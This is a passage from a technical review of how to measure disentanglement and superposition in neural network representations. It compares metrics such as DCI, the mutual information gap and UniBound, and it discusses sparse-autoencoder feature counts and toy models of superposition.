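One of the two kinds of predictor Eastwood and Williams used was the lasso, a linear fit that penalizes the sum of the absolute weights. In the rotated encoding, units 1 and 3 are exact copies, so the penalty is the same however the fit divides the weight between them. In practice, the lasso often puts all the weight on one copy. The fit is then a = u₁ + u₂, which raises the compactness of the rotated encoding from 0 to 1/2 and leaves its modularity at 0.

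Their other predictor was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. A tree repeatedly splits the inputs by whether one unit's activation exceeds a threshold. In the curved encoding, unit 3 is useless for the first split because its activation does not indicate the sign of a. Once a split on unit 1 separates positive from negative values of a, either unit can rank the inputs in each group by a. If each later split uses one of the two units at random, and importance is the share of variance that each split removes, unit 3 gets an eighth of the importance for a. Modularity stays at 1, but compactness falls to about 0.73.

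Carbonneau and colleagues confirmed that the lasso misses duplicate copies of a factor. When they stored each factor in four identical units, compactness was 1.0 with the lasso and 0.4 with a random forest. The lasso also gave modularity and compactness scores above 0.3 to pure noise, because its penalty pushes some weights to zero and leaves others nonzero by chance. They recommend DCI with a random forest as the best all-round metric, although it was the slowest they tested and needs careful tuning.

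The predictor also affects comparisons between trained networks. Eastwood and Williams generated pictures of a teapot that varied in two viewing angles and three colour values, and trained several networks to represent each picture with ten numbers. With the lasso as the predictor, the networks InfoGAN and β-VAE had modularity scores of 0.75 and 0.66. With a random forest, they scored 0.91 and 0.90, so InfoGAN's apparent advantage almost disappeared.

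### Information and ease of use

A weak predictor can miss information that a stronger one would find, so informativeness mixes how much a representation contains with how easy it is to use. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, separate the two. They train a series of predictors of increasing capacity, such as forests with deeper and deeper trees, and plot the error against the capacity κ. Explicitness is then

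E = 1 − A / (½ × (κ_max − κ_min) × (ℓ_base − ℓ_best))

where A is the area between the error curve and the lowest error that the representation allows, ℓ_base is the error of a trivial guess, and ℓ_best is the lowest error possible in principle. E is 1 if the weakest predictor already does as well as any other. It is 0 if the error falls in a straight line from ℓ_base to ℓ_best as capacity grows.

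Eastwood and colleagues tested the scores on a mixed code, in which every unit held a weighted sum of all seven factors that varied across a set of photographs of a robot arm. With neural networks as predictors, modularity was 0.13 and compactness 0.22, but informativeness and explicitness were both 1. With random forests, explicitness fell to 0.72, probably because a tree splits on one unit at a time, while recovering a factor from this code requires summing several units.

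They also trained 30 representations and measured how well linear predictors could use them for 14 further tasks. Performance correlated at 0.96 with explicitness and much more weakly with modularity and compactness. But the tasks favoured explicitness, because each required predicting either a weighted sum of the factors or whether one factor exceeded its median.

### The mutual information gap

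Information theory offers a way to score a representation without training a predictor. The mutual information I(u; v) between a unit u and a factor v is the number of bits by which knowing u reduces the uncertainty about v, and the entropy H(v) is the total uncertainty. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, compare the two units that carry the most information about each factor:

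MIG = average over factors of [I(u_best; v) − I(u_second; v)] / H(v)

This is the mutual information gap. We can compute it for the four encodings by dividing the range of each factor into ten equal bins, which makes H(v) equal to log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. In the aligned encoding, one unit carries all 3.32 bits and the others none, so the gap is 1. In the rotated encoding, the most informative unit has an exact copy, so the gap is 0. In the curved encoding, unit 3 carries all the information about a except its sign, which is one bit, so the gap is 1/3.32. In the split encoding, units 1 and 2 are equally informative about a, so the gap is 0.

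| Measure | Aligned | Rotated | Curved | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCI modularity (linear) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| DCI compactness (linear) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Error of a linear readout | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual information gap (10 bins) | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

With 100 bins instead of ten, the gap for the curved encoding would drop to 0.15, although nothing about the layer has changed.

The gap is the same for the rotated and split encodings, although only the rotated one mixes the factors. It measures compactness, but crudely. Carbonneau and colleagues found that it was 0 whether they stored each factor in two identical units or in four. It can also fail to detect a lack of modularity. If a single unit somehow stored both factors in full and every other unit were silent, the gap would be 1.

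### Does rotation count as entanglement?

The rotated encoding scores 0 on modularity, compactness and the mutual information gap, although it differs from the aligned encoding only by a rotation. Researchers disagree about whether its scores should be so low.

Carbonneau and colleagues think a disentangled representation does not need to store each factor in a single unit. They point out that rotating a perfectly disentangled representation leaves its factors just as independent as before. In their view, a good metric would first find the rotation that best lines up the factors with the units, but none of the metrics they reviewed does this. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, hold that only one unit should relate to each factor in a truly disentangled model, and they designed the mutual information gap to be low when factors and units do not line up.

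Eastwood and Williams concede that their scores fail when the data depend on a linear mixture of factors whose joint distribution is unchanged by rotation. At best, a method can then recover the factors up to a rotation, so the factors' alignment with the units is arbitrary. A researcher could rotate each representation into the best alignment before scoring it, but Eastwood and Williams decided against this because it requires the true factors, which are not available for a model in use.

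*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) defines disentanglement through transformations. In its example, an object on a grid can move sideways, move up and down, or change colour. A representation is disentangled if activation space divides into subspaces such that each kind of change affects only its own subspace. This definition avoids the question of alignment because a subspace can have any number of dimensions and need not line up with any unit.

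All four encodings are disentangled by this definition if a dot that leaves one side of the picture reappears on the other, so that moves can always be combined and undone. In the rotated encoding, each kind of move changes the activations along its own direction. Only a affects units 1 and 3 in the curved encoding, and only a affects units 1 and 2 in the split encoding.

Higgins and colleagues also define a stricter, linear version, in which each change must act on its subspace as multiplication by a matrix. Storing an object's angle as its sine and cosine meets this requirement, because turning the object rotates the pair. A single unit that stores the angle and jumps back to zero after a full turn does not meet it, even though it is more compact.

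The definition depends on which changes count as separate. Turning an object 90 degrees about one axis and then about another gives a different result from making the turns in the opposite order. Rotations in three dimensions therefore cannot be divided into three independent kinds, and they all belong in one subspace. A metric that requires three rotation angles to be stored in three units is incompatible with this definition. The possible changes may also divide in unhelpful ways, such as into groups that mix colour with position. Higgins and colleagues assume that the world has a natural division but leave open how to find it.

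Whether to score subspaces or alignment with single units depends on what uses the representation. Subspaces are the natural choice if the next layer uses it, because a rotation does not hinder that layer. Alignment matters to a person who inspects single units, provided that those units are meaningful axes in trained networks.

Eastwood and colleagues proved a theorem for the case where there are as many units as factors, all with the same variance, and the predictor is linear. If modularity, compactness and informativeness are all 1, the units equal the factors except perhaps for their order and signs. If only informativeness and explicitness are 1, the units may be any invertible linear mixture of the factors. Explicitness is therefore unaffected by rotation, stretching or shearing, so it cannot show whether the factors lie along perpendicular directions.

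### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Much of this research aimed to train networks to separate the factors without labels. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible in general. Their theorem assumes two or more independent factors with a continuous distribution, and places no restriction on the process that turns factors into data. There are then infinitely many ways to redefine the factors so that the new ones have the same distribution as the old ones, but each new factor depends on all the old ones. Both sets account for the data equally well, so a learner that sees only the data cannot identify the original factors.

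The factors a and b can be mixed into two new factors, a′ and b′, that are also independent and uniform between −1 and 1. We can convert each factor to a normally distributed variable by matching percentiles, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and convert back. The rotation doesn't change the distribution, because a two-dimensional normal distribution looks the same from every direction. Rotating a and b without converting them would be detectable, because it would turn the square of possible values into a diamond. With the conversion, the dot at (0.8, 0.6) becomes (0.87, 0.24). A network that stored a′ and b′ in two units could model the pictures exactly as well as one that stored a and b.

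Extra information or assumptions can break this tie. Locatello and colleagues suggested three sources: letting the learner act on the world, giving it groups of examples known to share a factor, and using the order of events in time. Suppose a dot moves only sideways between two frames of a film. Then b stays the same, while a′ and b′ generally both change. A learner that assumes only one factor changes between frames can therefore reject a′ and b′.

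Hyvärinen and Morioka had already proved in 2016 that changes in the factors' statistics over time can make them recoverable, up to limited ambiguities. Khemakhem and colleagues (2020) extended such guarantees to cases where the learner also observes another variable, such as a class label. The factors must be independent once that variable is known, and their distribution must vary enough with it. These results do not contradict the impossibility theorem, because each relies on information that the theorem assumes the learner lacks.

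Existing methods might still succeed in practice despite the theorem, perhaps because real data and network designs happen to favour the right factors. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets, using 50 random starting points for each setting, and scoring them with six metrics. The training method explained only 37 percent of the variance in scores. Adding the method's penalty strength raised this to 59 percent, and the rest came from the random start.

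They found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. Settings that scored well on one dataset and metric matched or beat randomly chosen settings on another dataset and metric in only 55 percent of trials. Higher scores also did not reliably allow a classifier to learn from fewer examples, though this last result is less conclusive because so few of the models were well disentangled.

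A longer follow-up, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the metrics do not always agree about which models are disentangled. Carbonneau and colleagues found the same when they trained β-VAE with 36 settings on each of two datasets. Rankings from different metrics often correlated weakly, and sometimes negatively, so the choice of metric could determine which model a researcher kept.

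### Factors stored twice

*Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition* (Tokui and Sato, 2021) shows that the mutual information gap can miss duplicated factors because it compares units two at a time. Suppose a layer stores each factor in its own unit and also holds a rotated copy of all the factors in a second group of units. No single unit in the second group carries much information about any one factor, so the gap stays large. But the second group as a whole contains every factor, so the layer stores each one twice.

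Their remedy is to compare each unit with all the others together. Partial information decomposition divides what a representation reveals about a factor v into four parts. If u is one unit and w is the set of all the other units, then

I(v; u, w) = unique(u) + unique(w) + redundant + complementary

Unique information is present in u but not in w, or the reverse. Redundant information is present in both. Complementary information appears only when u and w are combined. For example, (a + b)/2 and (a − b)/2 each leave a uncertain, but together they determine it.

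Researchers have not agreed on exact definitions of the four parts, but all candidates must satisfy

I(v; u) = unique(u) + redundant

I(v; w) = unique(w) + redundant

Subtracting one equation from the other gives I(v; u) − I(v; w) = unique(u) − unique(w). Since unique(w) cannot be negative, this difference is a lower bound on unique(u), however unique information is defined. Tokui and Sato's metric, UniBound, takes the largest such difference for each factor, sets it to zero if it is negative, divides it by H(v), and averages over the factors.

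They checked the metric on a case they could solve exactly, with five normally distributed factors that each had their own slightly noisy unit. They then added five units containing a rotated copy and gradually reduced the noise in the copy. In the limit, the most informative added unit carries less than a tenth as much about a factor as that factor's own unit, but the five added units together carry just as much. The mutual information gap falls only from 1.63 to 1.47, while UniBound falls from 1.63 to 0. (Both can exceed 1 here because the factors are continuous.)

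Tokui and Sato also found this kind of duplication in trained networks. On a dataset of simple shapes, a method called FactorVAE had a higher mutual information gap than β-VAE but a low UniBound score. The decomposition showed that FactorVAE tended to store a factor redundantly across several units.

UniBound does not settle the dispute over rotation, because it gives the same values as the mutual information gap on the four encodings, including 0 for the rotated one. It is also harder to estimate in large layers when no formula for the activations' distribution is available. Carbonneau and colleagues note that estimates of mutual information become unreliable with many units and too few inputs.

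### Concept subspaces in language and speech models

The factors behind ordinary text are unknown, and few researchers expect a language model to give each one its own unit. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, therefore score subspaces instead of units. A concept in their framework is a labelled property, such as the gender of the person a text describes. They first estimate a subspace for the concept, then train linear classifiers on the activations inside and outside that subspace. This gives four measures:

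- **Retention:** how accurately a classifier identifies the concept from inside the subspace.
- **Leakage:** how accurately it identifies the concept from what remains outside.
- **Purity:** how often a classifier gets another concept wrong from inside the subspace.
- **Interference:** how often it gets the other concept wrong from what remains outside.

If the subspace contains the concept, retention should be high and leakage low. If the concept is disentangled from the other concept, purity should be high and interference low.

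Naowarat and colleagues applied these measures to BERT, a language model, using short biographies labelled with one of two genders and one of 28 professions, and to HuBERT, a speech model, using 39 speech sounds and the speaker's identity. The table gives their results for LEACE, a method designed to erase a concept by removing the directions along which activations vary with its labels. All numbers are percentages, with the best achievable value in brackets.

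| Subspace | Other concept | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Profession | 99.3 (99.1) | 58.6 (53.5) | 70.0 (70.0) | 26.5 (25.3) |
| Profession | Gender | 76.0 (74.7) | 30.0 (30.0) | 26.6 (46.5) | 15.1 (0.9) |
| Speech sounds | Speaker | 82.6 (87.8) | 29.6 (7.8) | 94.3 (97.3) | 21.2 (20.1) |
| Speaker | Speech sounds | 48.9 (79.9) | 54.4 (2.7) | 88.3 (92.2) | 12.5 (12.2) |

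Disentanglement can be asymmetric. Erasing the gender subspace hardly affected the prediction of profession, but erasing the profession subspace raised the error rate for gender from 0.9 to 15.1 percent. The gender subspace has only one dimension, which limits how much it can overlap with anything else. Some of the overlap may also come from the data, since men and women are not equally common in every profession.

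The results for BERT also depend on the method used to find the subspace. When Naowarat and colleagues used the weights of an ordinary classifier instead of LEACE, retention for gender was again 99.3 percent, but leakage was 98.7 percent. Removing the classifier's direction left almost all the information about gender in place. BERT evidently stores gender redundantly, so a subspace that predicts a concept well may not be the only place the model stores it.

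In HuBERT, speech sounds and speakers were well disentangled, but the speaker subspace captured speaker identity poorly. It was estimated from 40 people and tested on 40 others. Using 1,172 people and the same number of dimensions raised retention to only 60.9 percent. With 500 dimensions, retention reached 77.4 percent, but the error rate for speech sounds inside the subspace fell from 89.0 to 30.2 percent, so the larger subspace also contained considerable information about which sound was being spoken. This model may not have a low-dimensional subspace that captures speaker identity in general.

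### Transformers trained on known factors

Real text has no true list of factors to compare with. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by generating sequences from five hidden processes that ran side by side. At each step, every process produced a symbol, and each combination of five symbols had its own token in a vocabulary of 432. Nothing in a token showed that it had parts. They then trained small transformers to predict the next token.

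To predict well, a network has to track what the tokens so far imply about the state of each process. This takes three probabilities per process, one for each state, and any two determine the third. A network could track the five processes separately, using 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, or track all combinations of their states jointly, using 3⁵ − 1 = 242. Because the processes are independent, tracking them separately loses no information.

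The trained networks used the separate form. At the start of training, about 100 directions were needed to cover 95 percent of the variance in the activations. By the end, 11 were enough, whereas the joint form would have needed 135. The main network had only 120 units in its residual stream, so it could not have held the joint form. Networks with 480 units provide stronger evidence, because they had room for the joint form and still separated the processes.

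Shai and colleagues then tested whether the processes occupied perpendicular subspaces. They varied the symbols of each process in turn while holding the other four fixed, and counted the directions needed to cover 95 percent of the resulting variance. The counts for the five processes added up to 14, while the pooled data needed 12. The two numbers would be equal if the subspaces shared no directions, so the separation was nearly complete. It was already present in the vectors that the network assigns to tokens, before any further processing.

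These networks come close to disentanglement as Higgins and colleagues define it. But the tests did not check whether the subspaces line up with single units, so a network could pass all of them with a DCI modularity near zero.

In a further experiment, the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, so beliefs about the five processes become correlated, and storing them separately loses information. The networks' representations still shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed at that size when there was little noise, but with more noise they slowly expanded and the networks' predictions improved.

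Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in bias toward separating factors, even when this makes their predictions less accurate. They offer this as a reason for optimism in response to Kumar and colleagues' work on fractured, entangled networks. Part of the result may have a simpler explanation. Tracking each process separately probably provides most of the improvement in prediction, and modeling the correlations between processes adds only a little, so ordinary training would learn the separate form first even without a built-in bias toward it. Comparing how much each form reduces prediction error early in training would help distinguish the two explanations.

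## Superposition: counting features when there are more features than dimensions

Shai and colleagues trained transformers on few enough processes that each could have its own subspace. A model trained on ordinary text may need to distinguish far more people, places and topics than a layer has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks do this by superposition, storing more features than dimensions along overlapping directions. If they are right, the number of dimensions in a layer does not limit the number of features, which has to be measured separately.

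### Superposition and units that respond to several things

Researchers first used superposition to explain polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in the image classifier ResNet50. One unit responded to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a unit is polysemantic only if it is strongly active for two distinct concepts and changing its activation changes the network's behaviour for both.

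Superposition makes some units polysemantic. If ten features each activate at least one of five units, some unit must respond to more than one feature. But a layer can have polysemantic units without superposition. In the rotated encoding, every unit responds to both factors, although there are only two factors and their directions are perpendicular. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* explains the ResNet50 examples as the result of such a change of axes.

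A definition of superposition therefore has to refer to feature directions, not units. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines features as being in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder of a specified kind can recover each of them to within a stated error. The rotated encoding fails the first condition, and a layer that merges two features so that they can't be separated again fails the second.

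### Why sparse features can share dimensions

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a small network that compresses n features into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column Wᵢ of W is the direction that stores feature i. Each feature is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, which can be weighted more heavily for some features than for others.

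Suppose the network has two equally important features and one dimension. It can store one feature and ignore the other, or store both in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1). If it stores both, the input (0.8, 0) gives h = 0.8. The values before the ReLU are 0.8 and −0.8, and the ReLU turns the second into zero, so the output matches the input. The output is wrong only when both features are present. For example, the input (0.8, 0.6) gives h = 0.2 and an output of (0.2, 0), which is wrong for both features.

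Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is present. With zero bias, the average squared error of the opposed pair is p²/3. A network that ignores one feature does best by guessing that feature's average, which gives an error of p/3 − p²/4. If both features are always present, the error is 0.333 when they share a dimension and 0.083 when one is ignored. If each is present in 5 percent of inputs, the errors are 0.0008 and 0.0160. Sharing gives the lower error whenever p is below 4/7.

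The ReLU is essential because it removes the false reading of −0.8. Elhage and colleagues note that without it, a network never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions. Shi and colleagues also compare decoders with and without a ReLU. In the opposed pair, a linear decoder recovers at most half of each feature's variance, however sparse the features are, while a ReLU decoder recovers a share that approaches 100 percent as the features become rarer.

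The choice of decoder also matters in larger layers. According to Shi and colleagues, the number of dimensions a single linear map needs to read back every combination of K active features grows almost as K². Ignoring constants, this comes to about 40,000 dimensions for 200 active features. The compressed-sensing example with a million possible features needed only about 1,700 because its decoder searches for the sparsest explanation.

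Superposition appeared in the trained networks as the theory predicts. With 20 features of decreasing importance and five dimensions, a network trained on dense features stored the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, the less important ones began to share dimensions, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Features that tended to occur together usually got perpendicular directions, where they could not interfere, while features that never occurred together often got opposite directions.

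With five equally important sparse features and two dimensions, the directions formed a regular pentagon. When one feature is fully active, its two neighbours get false readings of 0.31 and the other two get −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a slightly negative bias reduces the positive ones. The network makes up for the bias by lengthening all five directions.

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to compute the absolute value of 100 features with 40 units, this time with a ReLU in the hidden layer. Each unit represented a single feature when the features were dense, but when they were sparse, many units had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for others. Nearly all of such a unit's strongest activations come from its main feature, so a researcher who looks only at those activations could easily miss the other features.

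### Feature dimensionality

To measure how much of a dimension each feature has to itself, Elhage and colleagues defined the dimensionality of feature i as

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length one. The numerator is large if the network stores the feature at all. The denominator adds up how far every feature, including i itself, extends along the direction of feature i. For features of length one:

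- **Own direction:** all other features are perpendicular, so D = 1/1 = 1.
- **Opposed pair:** the partner extends just as far in the opposite direction, so D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.
- **Pentagon:** the squared overlaps are 0.095 for each neighbour and 0.655 for each of the other two, so D = 1/(1 + 0.19 + 1.31) = 2/5.

A feature that the network has dropped has a D of 0. The D values of all features add up to at most the number of dimensions, and efficient arrangements reach that limit. For example, the five features in the pentagon each have a D of 2/5, which adds up to 2, the number of dimensions.

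When Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 30 dimensions on 400 equally important features, the values of D clustered at a few fractions. Besides 1/2 and 2/5, these included 2/3 for three features in a triangle, 3/4 for four in a tetrahedron and 3/8 for eight in a twisted cube. They think this geometry may be partly specific to their small networks.

The formula requires the true feature directions, which are known in a toy model but not in a real network. Most of the evidence for superposition in real networks is indirect, though Klindt and colleagues consider it ample. Elhage and colleagues, for example, relied mainly on their toy networks reproducing the kinds of polysemantic units that researchers had already found in larger networks.

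### Two clouds with the same dimensions

Measures of linear and intrinsic dimension can miss superposition completely. Suppose a layer has two units, and each input activates exactly one feature, chosen with equal probability, at a random value between −1 and 1. The activations form a cross if there are two perpendicular features, and a star of five lines through the centre if there are five features arranged in a pentagon.

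The two clouds have the same covariance matrix. In the cross, the variance along each direction is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. In the star, each feature is active for a fifth of the inputs, and the five squared overlaps with any direction add up to 5/2, so the variance is also 1/5 × 1/3 × 5/2 = 1/6. Both clouds have intrinsic dimension 1, because the share of inputs in a small ball around any point is proportional to the ball's radius.

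| Measure | Two perpendicular features | Five features in a pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance eigenvalues | 1/6, 1/6 | 1/6, 1/6 |
| Participation ratio | 2 | 2 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 1 | 1 |
| Active features per input | 1 | 1 |
| Dimensionality of each feature (D) | 1 | 2/5 |
| Number of features | 2 | 5 |

Only the last two rows differ, and both depend on the feature directions. More data would not raise the participation ratio or effective rank to the number of features, since neither can exceed the number of units.

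### An entropy-based count of features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, count features without knowing their true directions by using a sparse autoencoder's dictionary in their place. They run many inputs through the network and the autoencoder, and add up the size of each dictionary entry's activations. Dividing by the total for all entries gives each entry's share, pᵢ. The number of effective features is then

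F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

This is the formula for effective rank, but it uses shares of dictionary activity instead of shares of eigenvalues. A layer with N units has a superposition score of ψ = F/N, and Bereska and colleagues take a score above 1 as a sign of superposition.

If the pentagon features could only be positive and the autoencoder found all five directions, each entry would have a share of 1/5, so F would be 5 and ψ would be 2.5. Two perpendicular features would give an F of 2 and a ψ of 1, so this measure distinguishes the two cases. Rarely used entries add less to the count, so four entries with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give an F of 2.56.

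F can be smaller than the number of dimensions needed to hold the features without interference, although Bereska and colleagues, citing Shannon's theorem on compression, describe it as the smallest number of units that could do so. The theorem limits how short a record of which entry occurred can be on average, not how many perpendicular directions the features need. Four independent features need four dimensions to avoid overlapping, however rarely three of them occur. If a network stored the four features in the last example in three dimensions, they would have to overlap, but ψ would be only 2.56/3 = 0.85. The toy model suggests that such errors could be common, because rare features are the most likely to share dimensions and also contribute the least to F.

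The score can also be too high. The entries of a ReLU autoencoder cannot be negative, so a feature that takes both signs needs two entries. For the cross in the table above, a perfect autoencoder would have four equally active entries, which gives a ψ of 2 even though no features overlap. It is safer to treat F as a measure of how widely activity is spread over a dictionary, and to compare it between similar networks. Bereska and colleagues also recommend comparisons over absolute counts.

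They also considered applying effective rank to the covariance of the dictionary entries, but rejected it because they expected the rank to be no higher than the number of units. That limit holds for a linear encoder, but the rank can exceed it when the encoder uses a ReLU. For example, the ReLU in the split encoding turns one signed quantity into two units.

### Tests on small networks

Bereska and colleagues tested the count on 100 toy networks of the kind that Elhage and colleagues designed, each compressing 20 features into five dimensions at a different sparsity. They computed reference values from the networks' weights, then trained autoencoders with 40 entries on the activations alone. The counts from the autoencoders correlated with the reference values at 0.94. An older measure based on the total size of the weights worked well on the toy networks' weights but failed on those of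 the autoencoders. The high correlation shows that F ranks networks well by their degree of superposition, but it is weaker evidence that any single value is right.

In another test, Bereska and colleagues gradually reduced the number of dimensions available to networks that reverse or sort short sequences of symbols. The score rose towards 1 and stopped there, at about 12 effective features for reversal and 10 for sorting. With fewer dimensions, the networks lost features and began to fail. This result fits the theory, because superposition requires sparse features and these tasks probably use most of their features on every input.

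Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units, illustrates the difference between superposition and polysemanticity. Marshall and Kirchner found that dropout makes units more polysemantic, because the network spreads each feature over several units, which protects the feature when some are switched off. In later experiments by Bereska and colleagues, dropout reduced the number of effective features by up to half. They suggest that the extra copies take up room that other features would have used.

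### Layers of a language model, and grokking

Bereska and colleagues tested the count on Pythia-70M, a language model with 512 units per layer, by applying existing autoencoders with 32,768 entries to each layer. Counts were highest in the outputs of the multilayer perceptrons, lower in the residual stream and lowest in the attention outputs. They rose in the early layers, fell in the middle ones, rose again and then fell before the output.

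The peak was in the second perceptron (numbered 1), but its height is uncertain because the paper's text gives 5,600 effective features, from about 21,000 active entries, while a figure shows about 10,000, or 20 times the number of units. Bereska and colleagues compare the early peak to the rise and fall in intrinsic dimension that Ansuini and colleagues found in image classifiers. That pattern does not include the later rise in effective features. Each layer also has its own autoencoder, so some of the differences between layers may come from the autoencoders.

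The count also changed during grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to solve new examples long after memorising its training examples. Bereska and colleagues trained a small network on 40 percent of the possible pairs to add numbers modulo 53. The number of effective features fell sharply when the network began to answer the remaining pairs correctly. They suggest that the network replaced a large table of memorised answers with a compact rule.

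During training, the count correlated at 0.91 with the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity based on how the error responds to small changes in the weights. This is weak support, because any two quantities that fall during training will correlate, and the experiment used only one random starting point. The timing of the drop in the count is more informative, because the local learning coefficient fell gradually, without a sudden drop.

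### Superposition and adversarial examples

Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition might help explain adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly to cause a network to make mistakes. In their toy networks, superposition makes the output for one feature depend slightly on every other feature that overlaps with it, so an attacker can change many of them a little and the effects add up. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable, and their vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension.

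If superposition is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, training a network on adversarial examples should reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues tested this prediction on image classifiers of several designs and sizes, using tasks with two to ten classes. With two classes, adversarial training raised the number of effective features, in some cases doubling it. With ten classes, it usually lowered the number, by up to 60 percent. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In ResNet-18, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the late layers gained up to four times as many.

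Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while one without it has to drop features. The results count against the simple version of the hypothesis, in which more robustness always means less superposition. The experiments never changed superposition directly, so they do not rule out that it contributes to adversarial examples.

The autoencoders could also account for some of the change. They used the same sparsity penalty for every network, which has less effect on large activations than on small ones. If adversarial training changes the size of the activations, and nobody rescales them first, the number of active entries can change even if the features stay the same.

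### How much the count depends on the autoencoder

The number of features that researchers find grows with the size of the dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three autoencoders on the same layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The share of dead entries, which stayed silent over 10 million tokens, rose with size, but so did the number of live ones:

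| Dictionary entries | Dead entries | Live entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The layer was the same each time, so a plain count of live entries can't be a property of the layer alone.

Part of the growth may come from feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one feature into several narrower ones. Splitting raises the count even when entries are weighted by their activity. If one of five equally active features splits in half, F rises from 5 to 5.7, and if all five do, F doubles. Bereska and colleagues tested for this in a small network trained on simple logical tasks. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, F levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a weak penalty F kept growing, and with a very strong one the features disappeared. They concede that it is often unclear whether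 a larger autoencoder discovers narrower features or creates them.

A good score on the usual tests does not guarantee that an autoencoder has found the network's features. Shi and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues, who trained autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting positions. These autoencoders scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

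More optimistically, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) derives conditions under which a standard autoencoder recovers the true features. It reports that experiments with autoencoders trained on two large embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers, confirmed three of the theory's predictions. The proof assumes that the sparsity is set exactly right, though simulations suggest that some error is tolerable. This assumption is consistent with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that a badly chosen L0 produces wrong features. If the theory holds for ordinary language models, setting the sparsity correctly would make feature counts more trustworthy.

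The count also assumes that each feature is a straight direction. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a curve in a language model on which words are arranged by how well they rhyme with "door". An autoencoder rebuilt this curve from 23 entries, with labels such as words beginning with "Hor" and words containing "Port". None of the labels mentioned rhyme. An entropy-based count would treat these entries as separate features. Similarly, if a model stored the months in a circle and an autoencoder gave each month its own equally active entry, F would be 12, although the circle lies in only two dimensions.

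Grouping related entries could reduce this error. The researchers who found circles of weekdays and months in GPT-2 small grouped dictionary entries that pointed in similar directions, then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time to see what shape emerged. One of them describes this method in a comment on *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*. Counting each group as one feature would count a circle of months once, but the total would depend on how similar two entries must be to belong together.

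### When an unfinished network looks superposed

Errors can remain even when the true features are known. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) repeated Elhage and colleagues' toy experiments with 20 dimensions and different numbers of features. With 20 features, each can have its own direction, so none needs to overlap. But after 1,500 training steps, about 8 percent of the features appeared to be in superposition at a sparsity of 0.95, and about 82 percent at 0.99.

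These networks had not finished training. At a sparsity of 0.99, each feature is present in only one input in a hundred, so the network has few chances to learn a direction for it. When Bal continued training to 8,000 steps, every feature had its own direction and the error was close to zero. The same mistake could affect any study that trains networks for the same number of steps on data of different sparsity, because the sparsest data would seem to cause the most superposition even if it causes none.

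The exact percentages may be unreliable, because the formula for feature dimensionality printed in Bal's paper leaves out the step that scales Wᵢ to length one. The printed and original versions agree for features of length one, but a feature with almost no length scores close to 1 on the printed version and close to 0 on the original. This probably explains an impossible result elsewhere in the paper, where all 160 features appear to have their own dimension in a network with only 20. Features in a half-trained network often have the wrong length too, so the formula may have misclassified some of them. The main finding still holds, because a network with 20 dimensions can rebuild 20 independent features without error only if their directions are perpendicular.

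Bal also examined whether dictionary entries that point in the right direction respond to the right feature. The usual test counts a feature as found if some entry points almost exactly along or opposite to it. Bal trained autoencoders on a toy network that stored 22 features in eight dimensions, and checked whether each matching entry became active when its feature was present. Two of the 22 entries never did in a well-trained autoencoder, compared with 17 in a poorly trained one.

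Opposed pairs account for the failures in the well-trained autoencoder. If the test ignores sign, one entry matches both members of a pair, but its ReLU lets it respond to only one. Counting matching directions would therefore give two features, while the entropy-based count would include only the one that activates the entry.

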